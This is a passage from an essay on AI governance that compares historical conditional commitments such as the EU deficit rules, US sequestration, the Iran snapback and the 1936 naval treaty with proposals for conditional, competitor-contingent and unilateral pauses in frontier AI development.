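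The early stages went roughly as planned. The Commission reported on Germany in November 2002 and on France in April 2003, according to *The European Court of Justice and the Stability and Growth Pact*, and soon recorded an excessive deficit in each. The ministers agreed and set deadlines for both countries. After the deadlines passed, the Commission recommended that the ministers find both countries' measures inadequate and give them notice. The ministers voted on this on November 25, 2003, but did not reach the required majority, according to the European Court of Justice's *Judgment of the Court of Justice in Case C-27/04* (2004). The same day, they adopted a text that held the procedures "in abeyance" and relied on the two governments' own commitments.

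According to Mondaq's *ECJ Overturns Council Suspension of Deficit Proceedings Against Germany and France*, the Commission had wanted each country to cut its deficit by at least 0.8 percent of GDP in 2004 and bring it below 3 percent by 2005, under threat of penalties. For Germany, whose economy was then a little over €2 trillion, that meant cutting its deficit by about €17 billion in one year. The ministers kept the 2005 target in their own text but would not take the step that brought fines closer.

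This failure had little to do with measurement. The trigger was a single number from official statistics, far more precise than any trigger for dangerous AI, and the ministers themselves had decided that France and Germany had crossed it. But a minister who voted for penalties knew his own country might be next, and France and Germany were the two largest economies using the euro.

The Commission sued and won half of its case. The Court annulled the ministers' text because the Pact's rules listed the only situations in which the procedure could be put on hold, and because the ministers could not change their earlier recommendations without a Commission proposal. But it refused to annul the failed vote, reasoning that the Council takes no decision when it does not reach a majority, so there is nothing to annul. The judges accepted that a procedure may in practice be on hold simply because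 the ministers can't agree to continue it.

The ministers therefore could not formally suspend the rule, but they could get much the same result by doing nothing. King (2004) observed in *Commission go-slow over budget deficits* that the judgment appeared to leave them free to ignore the Commission's recommendations. Daniel Gros, who directed a think tank in Brussels, told VOA that on fines "it is the council that has the last word", though it was no longer free to use whatever procedure it liked.

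According to *Commissie*, a notice on a Dutch political website, the Commission accepted 2005 as the deadline after all, because until the judgment both countries had reason to believe that was the date they had to meet. In 2005 the governments also rewrote the Pact to allow longer deadlines and more mitigating circumstances. The revision was not necessarily bad, since some economists thought the original rule too rigid for a weak economy, but the governments made it after the rule had become inconvenient for two of the most powerful among them.

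### Automatic budget cuts in the United States

In 1985, Congress tried to make spending cuts happen without a further vote. The Gramm–Rudman–Hollings Act set a deficit target for each year on the way to a balanced budget. If the projected deficit was too high, spending would be cut automatically, largely across the board, in a process called sequestration.

The cuts were meant to be unattractive. Phil Gramm, one of the three senators, later testified that "it was never the objective of Gramm-Rudman to trigger the sequester," according to the Congressional Research Service's *Sequestration as a Budget Enforcement Process* (2013). He wanted the threat to force a compromise. By that standard, a year without automatic cuts would count as a success only if Congress had avoided them by reducing the deficit rather than by changing the law.

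Automatic spending cuts of about $11.7 billion took effect in 1986, the only significant ones before 2013, according to the Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank. Later that year the Supreme Court struck down the part of the law that let the Comptroller General, an official whom Congress could remove, determine the cuts. Congress repaired the trigger in 1987 by giving that job to the president's budget office, but the same law made the trigger easier to avoid by moving the date for a balanced budget from 1991 to 1993.

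In 1990, with the deficit far above its target, Congress passed a package of tax increases and spending cuts. It also replaced the deficit targets with limits on discretionary spending, which Congress sets each year, and a rule that the cost of new tax cuts and benefits must be offset (Keith, *Sequestration Procedures Under the 1985 Balanced Budget Act*, 2001). According to the Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Budget Controls in Effect Between 1985 and 2002* (2011), the new rules were meant to preserve the savings Congress had just enacted, while the old ones were meant to force it to enact more.

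It is hard to say whether the 1985 law had succeeded by then. The threat of large automatic cuts probably helped produce the 1990 package, as Gramm had hoped. The new triggers were also fairer in one respect, since a recession can raise the deficit without any decision by Congress. Yet Congress had never met the original goal, and it dropped the targets when enforcing them would have hurt most. Later, when the economy was strong, it avoided smaller automatic cuts too. The Congressional Research Service calculated that these would have taken $6.8 billion from discretionary spending for 2000 and $10.5 billion from other programs for 2001.

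The Budget Control Act of 2011 revived the threat of automatic cuts. Congress passed it together with an increase in the limit on government borrowing, and it was supposed to reduce deficits by at least $2.1 trillion over ten years, including $917 billion specified from the start (Labonte and Levit, 2011, *The Budget Control Act of 2011*). A committee from both parties and both chambers was to find the remaining $1.2 trillion. If Congress had not enacted a bill with those savings by January 15, 2012, automatic cuts would begin in 2013. The trigger was the absence of a law by a set date, so nobody needed to measure anything or accuse anyone. Congress did not enact such a bill, as the Congressional Research Service notes.

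This time the threat failed to force a compromise, and the cuts took effect. A law passed in early January 2013 delayed them by two months and made them smaller, but on March 1 about $85 billion came out of that year's budget, half of it from defense. Many members of both parties disliked the cuts, but stopping them required a new law, so they stayed in place until the parties could agree on something else.

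Congress soon eased the spending limits, raising them for two years at a time in laws passed in 2013, 2015, 2018 and 2019. The first increase was about $63 billion and the last was more than $300 billion. The 2013 law partly paid for its increase by extending automatic cuts to Medicare and some other programs two years past their original end in 2021. Congress was spending more immediately and promising to save later, which the automatic cuts were meant to prevent.

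The limits, as amended, still affected the annual budget eight years after the law passed, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Budget Control Act* (2019). Congress could loosen them whenever a majority and the president agreed, but each time it had to negotiate how much. The rule slowed Congress down and imposed real cuts in 2013, but it could not prevent higher spending once the parties agreed that they wanted it.

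### The snapback of sanctions on Iran

Under the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, the United Nations would lift its sanctions and Iran would limit its nuclear program. If Iran later broke the deal, restoring the sanctions would ordinarily require a new UN Security Council resolution, with nine of 15 votes and no veto from China, France, Russia, Britain or the United States. The deal therefore had to address the risk that any one of these five permanent members could protect Iran with a veto.

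Under Resolution 2231, any party to the Iran nuclear deal could notify the UN Security Council of what it believed to be "significant non-performance". Within 30 days, the Council would vote on a resolution to *continue* the sanctions relief, as paragraph 11, quoted in The Procedure of the UN Security Council's *Five members belonging to the Non-Aligned Movement*, provides. If that resolution did not pass, the old sanctions would return, a mechanism diplomats call the "snapback". A permanent member friendly to Iran could not use its veto to stop them, since a veto would defeat the resolution that kept the relief in place.

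The Council adopted the design unanimously, according to the United Nations' *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement* (2015). Russia and China therefore voted to give up their veto over a future decision about Iran. This may have been easy for them in 2015, when the deal was new and might never fail.

The trigger was much vaguer than the European deficit limit because it depended on what one party believed. It also left room to argue about who counted as a party. In 2020, two years after leaving the deal, the United States tried to start the process. Almost all the other Council members held that it had lost the right to do so, and they treated the sanctions as still lifted.

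France, Germany and Britain had never left the deal, and they gave notice on August 28, 2025. Security Council Report's *Vote on a Draft Resolution to Delay the “Snapback” of UN Sanctions* (2025) sets out their case. Iran held more than 8,400 kilograms of enriched uranium, over 40 times the agreed limit. It was running thousands of advanced centrifuges and had restricted international inspections. The three governments had offered to extend the deal if Iran restored access for inspectors, accounted for its most highly enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States, but said Iran had not taken up the offer. They also faced a deadline, because Resolution 2231 and the power to restore sanctions were both due to expire on October 18.

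The mechanism then worked as designed. On September 19, a resolution to continue the relief received only four votes, from Russia, China, Algeria and Pakistan (Mishra, 2025, for UN News). A week later, a Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month extension received the same four votes. The sanctions returned on September 27. Even if either resolution had won the nine votes it needed, France, Britain or the United States could have vetoed it.

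Russia and China refused to accept the result. With Iran, they argued that the notice was "null and void" because the three European countries had sided with the United States after it left the deal in 2018, had kept some sanctions of their own and had not first exhausted the deal's remedies. The argument is a weak response to the size of Iran's stockpile, but the underlying complaint is partly fair, because Iran had no comparable way to penalize the United States for leaving.

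They could also obstruct the sanctions by blocking efforts to monitor them. The snapback revived a committee and a panel of experts to monitor compliance, but the Council could appoint the experts only by consensus and never did, according to Nichols (2026), in *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran*. On September 17, 2026, after a year without a panel, Russia and China vetoed a resolution to extend the panel's mandate, although 11 members voted for it. The negotiators of 2015 had ensured that no veto could stop sanctions from being restored, but had left the veto in place for the decisions needed to monitor them.

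Whether the sanctions are now in force is disputed. The Associated Press' *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts* (2026) describes them as still in effect, including a freeze on Iranian assets and a ban on arms deals. The Russian delegation argued that Resolution 2231 had expired in October 2025 and that the Council no longer had a legal basis to discuss the matter, according to Anadolu's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026). An American envoy told the Council that the experts would have exposed forbidden cooperation between Iran and its partners. This accusation comes from a government trying to isolate Iran, and without a panel nobody can test it impartially.

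Iran had accumulated 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60 percent, a short technical step from the 90 percent needed for weapons. Inspectors have been unable to verify what happened to this stockpile since Israel and the United States struck Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. The restored sanctions did not bring Iran back into compliance within a year, but their effect is impossible to isolate from that of the strikes and the war that began in 2026.

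### The naval treaty's escalator clause

In the 1930s the naval powers faced a problem much like that of a careful AI company with a careless rival. They wanted to limit the size of their battleships, but Japan, which had one of the largest navies, left the negotiations in London after Britain and the United States refused to recognize its right to a fleet as large as theirs. The others signed a treaty without Japan in 1936 that capped battleships at 35,000 tons.

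The treaty's limit on guns had its own conditional rule. Battleships could carry guns of up to 14 inches, but the maximum would rise to 16 inches if any party to the earlier Washington treaty, which included Japan, had not agreed to the 14-inch limit by April 1, 1937 (NavWeaps, *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*). Anthony Eden, the British foreign secretary, told Parliament that Japan had declined on March 27 (Hansard, 1937). The higher limit then applied without another negotiation. The signatories had chosen this default because they did not want to be bound by a limit that Japan refused.

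Article 25, the "escalator clause", covered the larger danger that a country outside the treaty would authorize, build or acquire a ship above the limits. According to the copy held by the National Library of New Zealand, any party could in that case depart from the limits as far as it considered necessary for its security, but had to tell the others exactly what it planned and why. The parties would then consult and try to keep the departures as small as possible. Three months after the first notice, every party was free to act unless they had agreed otherwise.

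Duff Cooper, the minister responsible for the British navy, defended these exits in July 1937. He argued that if circumstances might force a country to abandon its promise, the treaty should say so, because otherwise the country would make an excuse and break it. He also valued the treaty's separate requirement that parties announce their yearly building programs in advance, because he thought steps taken without warning caused more alarm than the same steps explained first. A. V. Alexander, speaking for the opposition, thought the exits too wide. Another article let a party change its yearly building program whenever it believed that new circumstances affected its security, and he said that if a government was determined to do as it liked, there was "nothing to hold it whatever". Duff Cooper also saw no reason to suppose that Japan would make it impossible for the others to keep their pledges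 (Hansard, 1937).

Less than four months later, Japan laid the keel of the *Yamato*, according to 19FortyFive's *The Yamato-Class Has a Message for Today’s Navy (And It Isn’t Pretty)*. The finished ship weighed about 70,000 tons fully loaded and had 18.1-inch guns. The treaty measured ships without fuel, so the weights aren't directly comparable, but the *Yamato* was still far above the treaty's limit.

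Japan kept the ship secret, so the parties had to decide whether the trigger had been met without seeing the evidence. In February 1938 Eden spoke of "persistent and cumulative reports" that Japan was building beyond the limits (Hansard, 1938). Britain, France and the United States asked Japan for explicit assurances that the reports were false, and warned that they would otherwise consider themselves free to exceed the limits. Japan refused. Britain invoked the clause at the start of April, explaining that the refusal left it no choice but to treat the reports as substantially correct, according to a newspaper account in Papers Past's *Naval Force*.

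Britain had in effect put the burden of proof on Japan. This was sensible, since only the builder could disclose the secret, and it led to the right conclusion. It also suited governments that already wanted larger ships. In March, British officials had told their American and French counterparts that it would probably be desirable to escalate without delay and hold any discussions during the following three months. Johnson reported to Washington, in *The Chargé in the United Kingdom (Johnson) to the Secretary of State*, that the French had been unable to establish that Japan was building such ships. France decided not to invoke the clause unless another European power exceeded the limit.

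The parties were right that Japan had exceeded the limit, but they badly underestimated by how much. In January 1938 the British, French and German naval attachés in Tokyo all thought the new ships would displace about 45,000 tons, and the Soviet attaché thought they would barely exceed 35,000, according to an essay on NavWeaps. In October 1942, when the *Yamato* had been at war for most of a year, American naval intelligence still put the class at 35,000 tons with 16-inch guns.

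On June 30, 1938, Britain, France and the United States signed a protocol that raised the limit on battleships to 45,000 tons. Duff Cooper told Parliament that this was more than Britain wanted but the lowest figure on which the parties could agree. The United States had given notice that it might also exceed the limit on guns, but the consultations kept the maximum at 16 inches. Britain announced that for the present it would build nothing above 40,000 tons, and said it trusted that the other European powers would do the same, according to Hansard (1938). Germany signed a similar protocol that day. It had accepted the 35,000-ton limit in 1937 while secretly building the *Bismarck* at more than 41,000 tons, so it was already breaking the agreement while the other countries were watching Japan.

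The clause did not restrain Japan, but it was meant only to stop the whole agreement from collapsing when an outsider ignored it, and for a while it did that. The parties moved together to a higher limit and kept telling one another what they were building. War began 14 months later, so it is impossible to know how long the new limit would have lasted.

### What a failed vote does

The ministers in Brussels in 2003 and the Security Council in 2025 each voted on a proposal that fell short of the required majority. The failed vote in Brussels protected the countries that had broken the rule, while the one in New York put Iran back under sanctions. The outcomes differed because the drafters had made different choices years earlier about what would happen if the members could not agree. Large groups often can't agree, particularly when a response is burdensome, so this choice may matter more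 than the wording of the trigger.

The American cuts support the same conclusion. In 2011 Congress had at least as much trouble agreeing on savings as the European ministers had agreeing on penalties, but its deadlock led to the cuts. A majority could still repeal them, and Congress did so in part after 2013. A default is therefore much stronger when the party it hurts cannot change it alone. Iran could not amend Resolution 2231, and its allies on the Council could not do so without other members' votes.

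A default that nobody can repeal still needs people to carry it out. American budget officials could make the cuts themselves by withholding money. UN sanctions require action by banks, ports and customs officers in many countries, including some whose governments deny that the sanctions exist. An automatic pause on AI could resemble either case, depending on who controlled the computing power.

The naval treaty differs from the other three because its trigger loosened the restraint, much as Karnofsky's escape clause for AI would. The signatories kept their limits until they gave notice, and notice led to three months of talks before anyone could build a larger ship. If the limits had lapsed automatically at the first credible report about Japan, the parties would have had less reason to negotiate a new ceiling. An automatic trigger can be valuable when it makes a restraint harder to avoid,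 but here it would have made the restraint easier to abandon.

None of these cases involved a temptation quite like that of automating AI research. France and Germany faced budget cuts worth less than 1 percent of GDP a year, and even that was enough to stop the procedure for penalizing them. Naval powers had more to lose, since a country with inferior battleships might lose a war, and they insisted on a way out before they signed. Governments escaped commitments that required fairly small sacrifices, which is a bad sign for commitments that require large ones. But an AI developer that takes the danger seriously has a reason to stop that most of these governments lacked, the fear that breaking the rule might destroy it.

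Iran accepted the strictest of the four rules, the snapback, to get relief from sanctions that were already hurting it. Others could impose the penalty by default, and Iran could not repeal it. The powers that designed the snapback did not accept a similar penalty for leaving the deal themselves. When governments in Brussels, Washington and London wrote rules for their own conduct, they kept the power to vote, repeal or withdraw.

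## Would it help to make each party's pause depend on the others'?

The naval powers of 1936 accepted a limit on their battleships partly because they could abandon it if a country outside the agreement built larger ones. AI developers want similar protection. Some of their leaders have said they would stop or slow down if everyone else did, but few will promise more than a short delay while a rival keeps developing AI. Several proposals therefore make each party's pause depend on what the others do.

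A working group led by two Berkeley professors states the condition in a report quoted by Weinberg (2026) in *Is a “Hardwired Pause” of AI Possible?* The report considers a world where leaders would rather pause if they were confident that others were pausing, or that someone would detect a defection reasonably soon.

Drafters can try to supply that confidence with an escape clause, a competitor-contingent commitment or an assurance contract. The choice matters most when a developer doesn't know what its rivals are doing. Under an escape clause, it must keep pausing until it has grounds to resume, whereas a competitor-contingent commitment lets it continue development until it has grounds to pause. An assurance contract binds its signatories only once enough parties have signed.

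### An exit if a rival pulls ahead

An escape clause like Karnofsky's protects a careful company from what it fears most, which is pausing while a careless rival takes the lead.

The protection depends on a forecast that a rival is about to pull ahead, and the company that wants to leave the commitment makes that forecast. Suppose three developers with the same escape clause cross a trigger within a few weeks. Each knows it should pause but sees the others still training. The others may be days from stopping, but nobody outside can tell, so each developer decides that its rivals have abandoned the promise and invokes the clause. All three keep training, even though each would have stopped if another had.

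An outsider can start the same process. If a fourth developer that never signed is about to overtake the leader, the leader may resume work. The other two then face two active rivals and can leave as well. The naval treaty slowed this process by requiring notice and three months of consultation. OpenAI must publicly announce that it is using its clause, but it doesn't have to consult rivals first. Anthropic's old clause didn't require that either.

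### A promise that depends on careful competitors

When Anthropic withdrew its pause rule in February 2026, it added three commitments about competitors in an appendix to version 3.0 of its policy. Two of them concern "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defined by its threshold for automated AI research.

| Situation | Evidence Anthropic needs | What it must then do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is ahead | "Clear evidence" that no competitor will soon develop a highly capable model | Make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay until it can, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
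| Competitors are careful | "Strong evidence" that every competitor with a highly capable model, or about to have one, can make such an argument | Match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay until it can |
| A competitor has a better safeguard | "Strong evidence" that the safeguard is a significant improvement, and that Anthropic could adopt it at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

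These terms remove most of the fear of being left behind. A company with a long lead can delay without being overtaken, and Anthropic's duty to delay ends once it no longer believes it has such a lead. If every rival is careful, Anthropic can be careful too without falling behind.

But the appendix doesn't require Anthropic to delay if even one careless competitor is close behind, which is the situation that worried Anthropic when it rewrote the policy. If four rivals can show that they have contained the risk of catastrophe and a fifth can't, Anthropic may carry on, because the duty to delay depends on having that evidence about all five.

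Suppose two companies adopted the commitment about careful competitors word for word. If both could make a strong case for safety, neither could lower its standards without breaking its promise. But both would be free to race if neither could make that case, and nothing in the commitment would get them to stop. Anthropic hopes that developers will invest in "legible demonstrations" of their safety work, so that rivals can see the evidence they need. A careful company has a selfish reason to publish such evidence, because it helps to keep Anthropic from lowering its standards.

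The standard of proof is high, though, and Anthropic will use its "best judgment" when it can't tell which situation it is in. It has declared that its threshold for automated AI research has been met, so whether commitments like these would require it to delay a model now depends largely on what it believes about its competitors, which outsiders can't see.

In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026) argues that getting companies to agree to a conditional pause is not strictly easier than persuading them to pause. A conditional promise requires them to act on ambiguous evidence about their rivals' intentions, which companies tend not to do.

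### A contract that binds nobody until enough sign

Crowdfunding websites use a simple assurance contract. Backers pledge money to a project but pay only if the pledges reach a target, so nobody pays for an underfunded project. A contract to pause AI could likewise take effect only once a specified group of developers had signed.

In the two-developer game described earlier, each developer gets 1 if both race and 3 if both pause. Suppose they can sign a contract to pause that takes effect only if both sign. A developer that signs loses nothing if its rival refuses, since both then race as they would have anyway. If the rival signs too, each gets 3 instead of 1. Each developer should therefore sign, whatever it expects the other to do.

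An assurance contract means no developer has to stop before the others, but it works only if somebody can enforce it, because once it is in force each developer could still get 5 by breaking it and racing alone.

Such a contract also becomes harder to design with more than two developers. Suppose there are five and the contract takes effect with four signatures. A developer that cares only about winning would do best to stay out and race while the other four pause. If all five hold out for that position, the contract never gets four signatures. Requiring all five to sign removes the temptation, but it gives the developer least worried about AI a veto.

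The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 shows how long a veto of this kind can last. It cannot enter into force until 44 named states have ratified it. The United States and China signed but never ratified it, so it has still not taken effect. With a deadline, signatories could at least stop waiting and try something else.

### What the developers offered in 2026

No frontier developers have announced a contract like this, but in 2026 many of the people who would have to sign one said publicly what they wanted. In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that each company and country was under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacked the tools to slow the whole frontier deliberately. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. Amodei signed,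 as did OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Google DeepMind.

The statement asks for the means to carry out a slowdown, but it doesn't ask for a slowdown or commit its signatories to anything. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, said he signed because it "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". Common knowledge is useful because a developer that would stop if its rivals did must also believe that they are willing to do the same, and that they know it is willing. Schulman also wanted companies to start designing the mechanisms before the government got involved.

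The word "pace" probably helped to attract signatures. Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier* quotes Daniel Eth, who compared a pause to stepping on the brakes, and pacing to not attaching a giant rocket engine to the car. People who disagree about pausing can agree about pacing, but they still have to decide how fast AI development may go and how to measure its speed.

On September 12, Amodei proposed a plan with three steps. In Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier*, each step depends on more parties than the last:

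- Each company gives outside evaluators roughly the access of an employee. Anthropic committed to this alone.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress". This needs the rest of the industry.
- Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. This needs China.

Only the first step binds Anthropic, and it doesn't slow anything down. But it makes a later slowdown easier to verify, so it is better evidence of sincerity than another statement. Amodei wanted the whole industry to slow together so that developers could gain time for safety work without giving up a commercial advantage or the American lead.

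Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had publicly agreed with him by that night, according to *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* (Parekh, 2026). Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells chips to all of them, had disagreed two days earlier. Parekh described the companies as proposing to slow themselves and asking the government to enforce the slowdown for everyone. Neither the US nor the Chinese government took up the idea at the time.

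Apart from Anthropic's promise about evaluators, these statements were closer to offers than commitments, though the Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) called them "new commitments". Each leader said yes to slowing down together, but nobody specified how many others had to join, how much they would slow down, or who would announce that the condition had been met. Without those terms, four companies can all agree to slow down and then wait for one another indefinitely.

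Outsiders also can't tell whether an offer of this kind is sincere. A company that wants to keep racing can safely promise to stop when everyone else does, if it expects that somebody will always refuse. When Anthropic earlier suggested a global mechanism for slowing AI, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he didn't think it was "a genuine call to slow down".

On September 29, 17 days after Amodei's essay, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, according to *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project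 optimism and police yourselves."

The accord got the main American companies to agree to one text, which an assurance contract would also have to do. But the companies made promises about oversight, which they can keep without slowing down. That may explain why Nvidia could sign less than three weeks after its chief executive had objected to slowing down. The text could still become more important, because the White House was considering turning it into binding regulation, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

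### Sixty days by law, fourteen alone

Amodei made a much more specific proposal in his second essay, published on November 30. The law would require a developer to wait before using a significantly more capable new model to improve later models. The wait would be perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and a government agency could lengthen it substantially. Amodei presented this as a way to prevent "full RSI", his name for recursive self-improvement without human intervention or understanding.

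Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait on its own, as an experiment. The difference between the two figures gives a rough idea of how much restraint Anthropic will accept without assurance about its rivals. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reported that OpenAI also called for guardrails.

A waiting period is a short pause that starts with every major new model and ends on a fixed date. Nobody has to prove that the model is dangerous, which avoids much of the trouble with capability triggers. Evaluators must still decide which models are significantly more capable, and a developer might try to avoid the wait by upgrading in many small steps.

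annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, had sketched a stricter version a few weeks earlier. A developer would send an auditor a "hash", a short fingerprint of a model's exact weights, and could then use the model only for safety testing until the wait was over. The rule would compare each new model with the last one that had completed its wait, so small improvements would eventually add up to a large one. Training could continue in the meantime. In an emergency, the auditor could release one named model early, for example to counter a harmful model that was already causing damage.

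Two analyses estimate how much time a wait would gain, both using a model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting organization. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) covers AI research and office work, and *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) covers superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

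| Length of the wait | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days, for a 60-day wait |

The delays are short because research doesn't stop during the wait. Developers keep using the best model that has already completed its wait, which is only slightly worse. If the help that AI gives researchers doubles every six months, a company restricted to models two months older has about four-fifths of the help it would otherwise have. If the help doubles every month, the company has only a quarter. The rule therefore slows research most when progress is fastest, which fits Amodei's description of it as "a control rod".

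The estimates rest on generous assumptions. Lifland assumed that the 60-to-90-day rule would begin in January 2027 and apply to every incremental improvement, though Amodei's wording covers only significantly more capable models. The figures are medians of wide distributions, and they all depend on the same model of how AI research speeds up. If that model is wrong, both groups are probably wrong in the same direction.

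In September, Amodei wrote that even an extra year or two before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. A 60-day wait would gain about a third of a year. In the same model, Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because its other research continues. Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate.

Even the 14-day wait could set a company back significantly if it waited alone. In CA23 (2026), *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, a pseudonymous critic argues that Anthropic is on course to end up with a lead of less than a month. If waiting 14 days with each new model really put Anthropic 37 days behind by the end, the experiment could use up the whole lead. Anthropic would then have a strong reason to drop it just before it became useful, unless its rivals had adopted it too.

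Amodei also wanted the government to be able to block training or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk to the public. That would be an if-then rule in which the government judged whether the risk was unacceptable. Lifland supported giving the government this power but expected its decisions to be contested, because the science of assessing risk is still weak. His group would rather limit the computing power that companies can use for AI research.

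### The argument over stopping alone

If every conditional promise can leave companies waiting for one another, perhaps one of them should stop without waiting. The blogger Scott Alexander argued against this idea in autumn 2026 in a post called *Against SURA*, short for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness". According to *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Alexander used the name for the view that companies worried about AI must stop whatever their rivals do, that worried employees must resign, and that a worried country must restrict AI even if others keep racing.

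Alexander preferred a global pause, which he called Plan A, but doubted that it would happen. Much of humanity's chance of survival therefore lay in Plan C, his name for everything else. He thought a campaign for unilateral stopping would damage that chance, since the companies it persuaded would be the careful ones. Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, agreed that if the leaders paused, the companies behind them would catch up and everyone would take more risks. (Mechanize, an AI company, sponsored his post, though he said that his views were independent.)

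Mowshowitz thought Alexander's strongest point was that a global pause is the best outcome but probably won't happen. He disagreed about what follows from that because, in his view, people who build something that might kill everyone need a very good reason not to stop, and reasonable versions of SURA would probably help even if the race continued. He also thought the two positions differed less in practice than they seemed to, since both sides want a global pause.

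Vitalik Buterin (2026), a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objected to Plan C itself in *Contra Scott on SURA*. In his summary, the companies that care about safety first race to widen their lead. Just before AI becomes dangerously superintelligent, they agree among themselves to pause and work on making one system safe. They release it at the last moment before the careless companies catch up. Buterin thinks people should act in ways that would improve the world if everyone did the same. Plan C fails that test because every company can believe it is the careful one and speed up.

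The pause in the middle of Plan C is an if-then commitment that no one has agreed to yet. The companies would have to negotiate its terms when it is triggered, which is when a lead is worth most, and after years of trying to beat one another. The theory of such commitments suggests that this is a bad time to start negotiating.

In a reply quoted in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026), Alexander repeated that his first choice was a mutual pause that included governments, and his second was a pause among the most safety-minded companies. But if the companies failed to agree, he saw no reason to press the better side to surrender. Similarly, he favored a treaty to abolish nuclear weapons but would not ask one country to give up its own while its enemies kept theirs.

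Pace answered with a different comparison, in which drug cartels are arming to overthrow the Mexican government and a group of citizens arms itself to do so first, planning to arrest the cartels and restore democracy afterward. The government would presumably stop both groups. The two analogies differ over whether the careful party is itself dangerous. A country can deter an attack by keeping its nuclear weapons without using them, whereas a company that stays in the AI race has to keep building the technology it fears. Alexander's comparison works best if the danger comes mainly from careless rivals, but it works badly if a careful company could also lose control of its AI.

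Much of this argument concerned a company that stops alone and never resumes. Irving defended a more modest plan in which one leading company announces that it has stopped its frontier training runs, or all its capabilities research. It defines the pause to suit its own teams and moves people to safety work and products instead of laying them off. It invites others to join and help tighten the definition. If nobody joins, it resumes training.

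This reverses the order of a competitor-contingent commitment, because the company acts first and looks for evidence afterward. Suppose a month of racing is worth 1 to a company, a month of joint pausing is worth 3 and a month of pausing alone is worth nothing. A company that races all year gets 12. One that pauses alone in January gets 11 over the rest of the year if its rival doesn't join and it resumes racing, or 33 if its rival joins. The January pause is worth trying if the chance that the rival joins is better than one in 22.

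The numbers are invented, and they assume that the company can return to its previous position after the pause. If losing a month halved its earnings for the rest of the year, the chance would have to be almost one in four. This suggests trying such a pause early, while the company can still recover from losing a month. The pause also needs a firm date for deciding whether others have joined. Otherwise the company may end up pausing alone indefinitely, which Alexander criticized, or resume before its rivals have had time to respond.

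### Pausing first and negotiating afterward

The AI Futures Project wants countries to take a similar approach. Lifland argues that the best course is to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the United States is serious, and then to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks fail and the Chinese government seems determined to race regardless, American developers should resume as slowly as they can without losing, while the United States tries to slow China down.

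Amodei, by contrast, opposes a pause, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first. He also seems to think that a slowdown in the US could make the risks very small. The AI Futures Project thinks making them that small would take many years of slowdown, far more than the American lead over China allows, so an agreement with China is probably necessary.

A pause is a more credible signal than an offer to pause, because it requires a sacrifice. But it also weakens the American bargaining position. Chinese developers can catch up while the talks continue, so their government has a reason to prolong the talks. The threat to resume is meant to prevent this, and it will work only if China believes that the United States would carry it out. American leaders would have to say both that AI is too dangerous to build and that they are ready to build it. These positions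 are consistent, since losing the race might be even worse, but they would be hard to explain to voters.

### Antitrust law and developers outside the agreement

An assurance contract would face the same antitrust problem as coordinated pausing. It is legally safer for a company to write an escape clause or a competitor-contingent commitment by itself, but it then has to guess what its rivals will do. Irving's unilateral pause has the same legal advantage, since the company can stop and wait without discussing it with anyone.

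Amodei acknowledged that some of the most useful kinds of coordination among companies were "legally challenging" and would require government support. A waiting period set by law avoids this problem because the companies don't have to agree on anything. It also addresses their fear of falling behind American competitors, since all of them would have to wait. This is a good reason to prefer a statute to a pledge, even a pledge that every company is willing to sign.

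A statute doesn't bind developers in China. If the American lead is about seven months, as Finke estimates, a 60-day wait that delayed American developers by 126 days would use up more than half of it. The comparison is rough, because the lead could grow or shrink as AI research speeds up. It still suggests that American developers could keep their lead through the wait Amodei proposed, but not through the extra year or two he hoped for.

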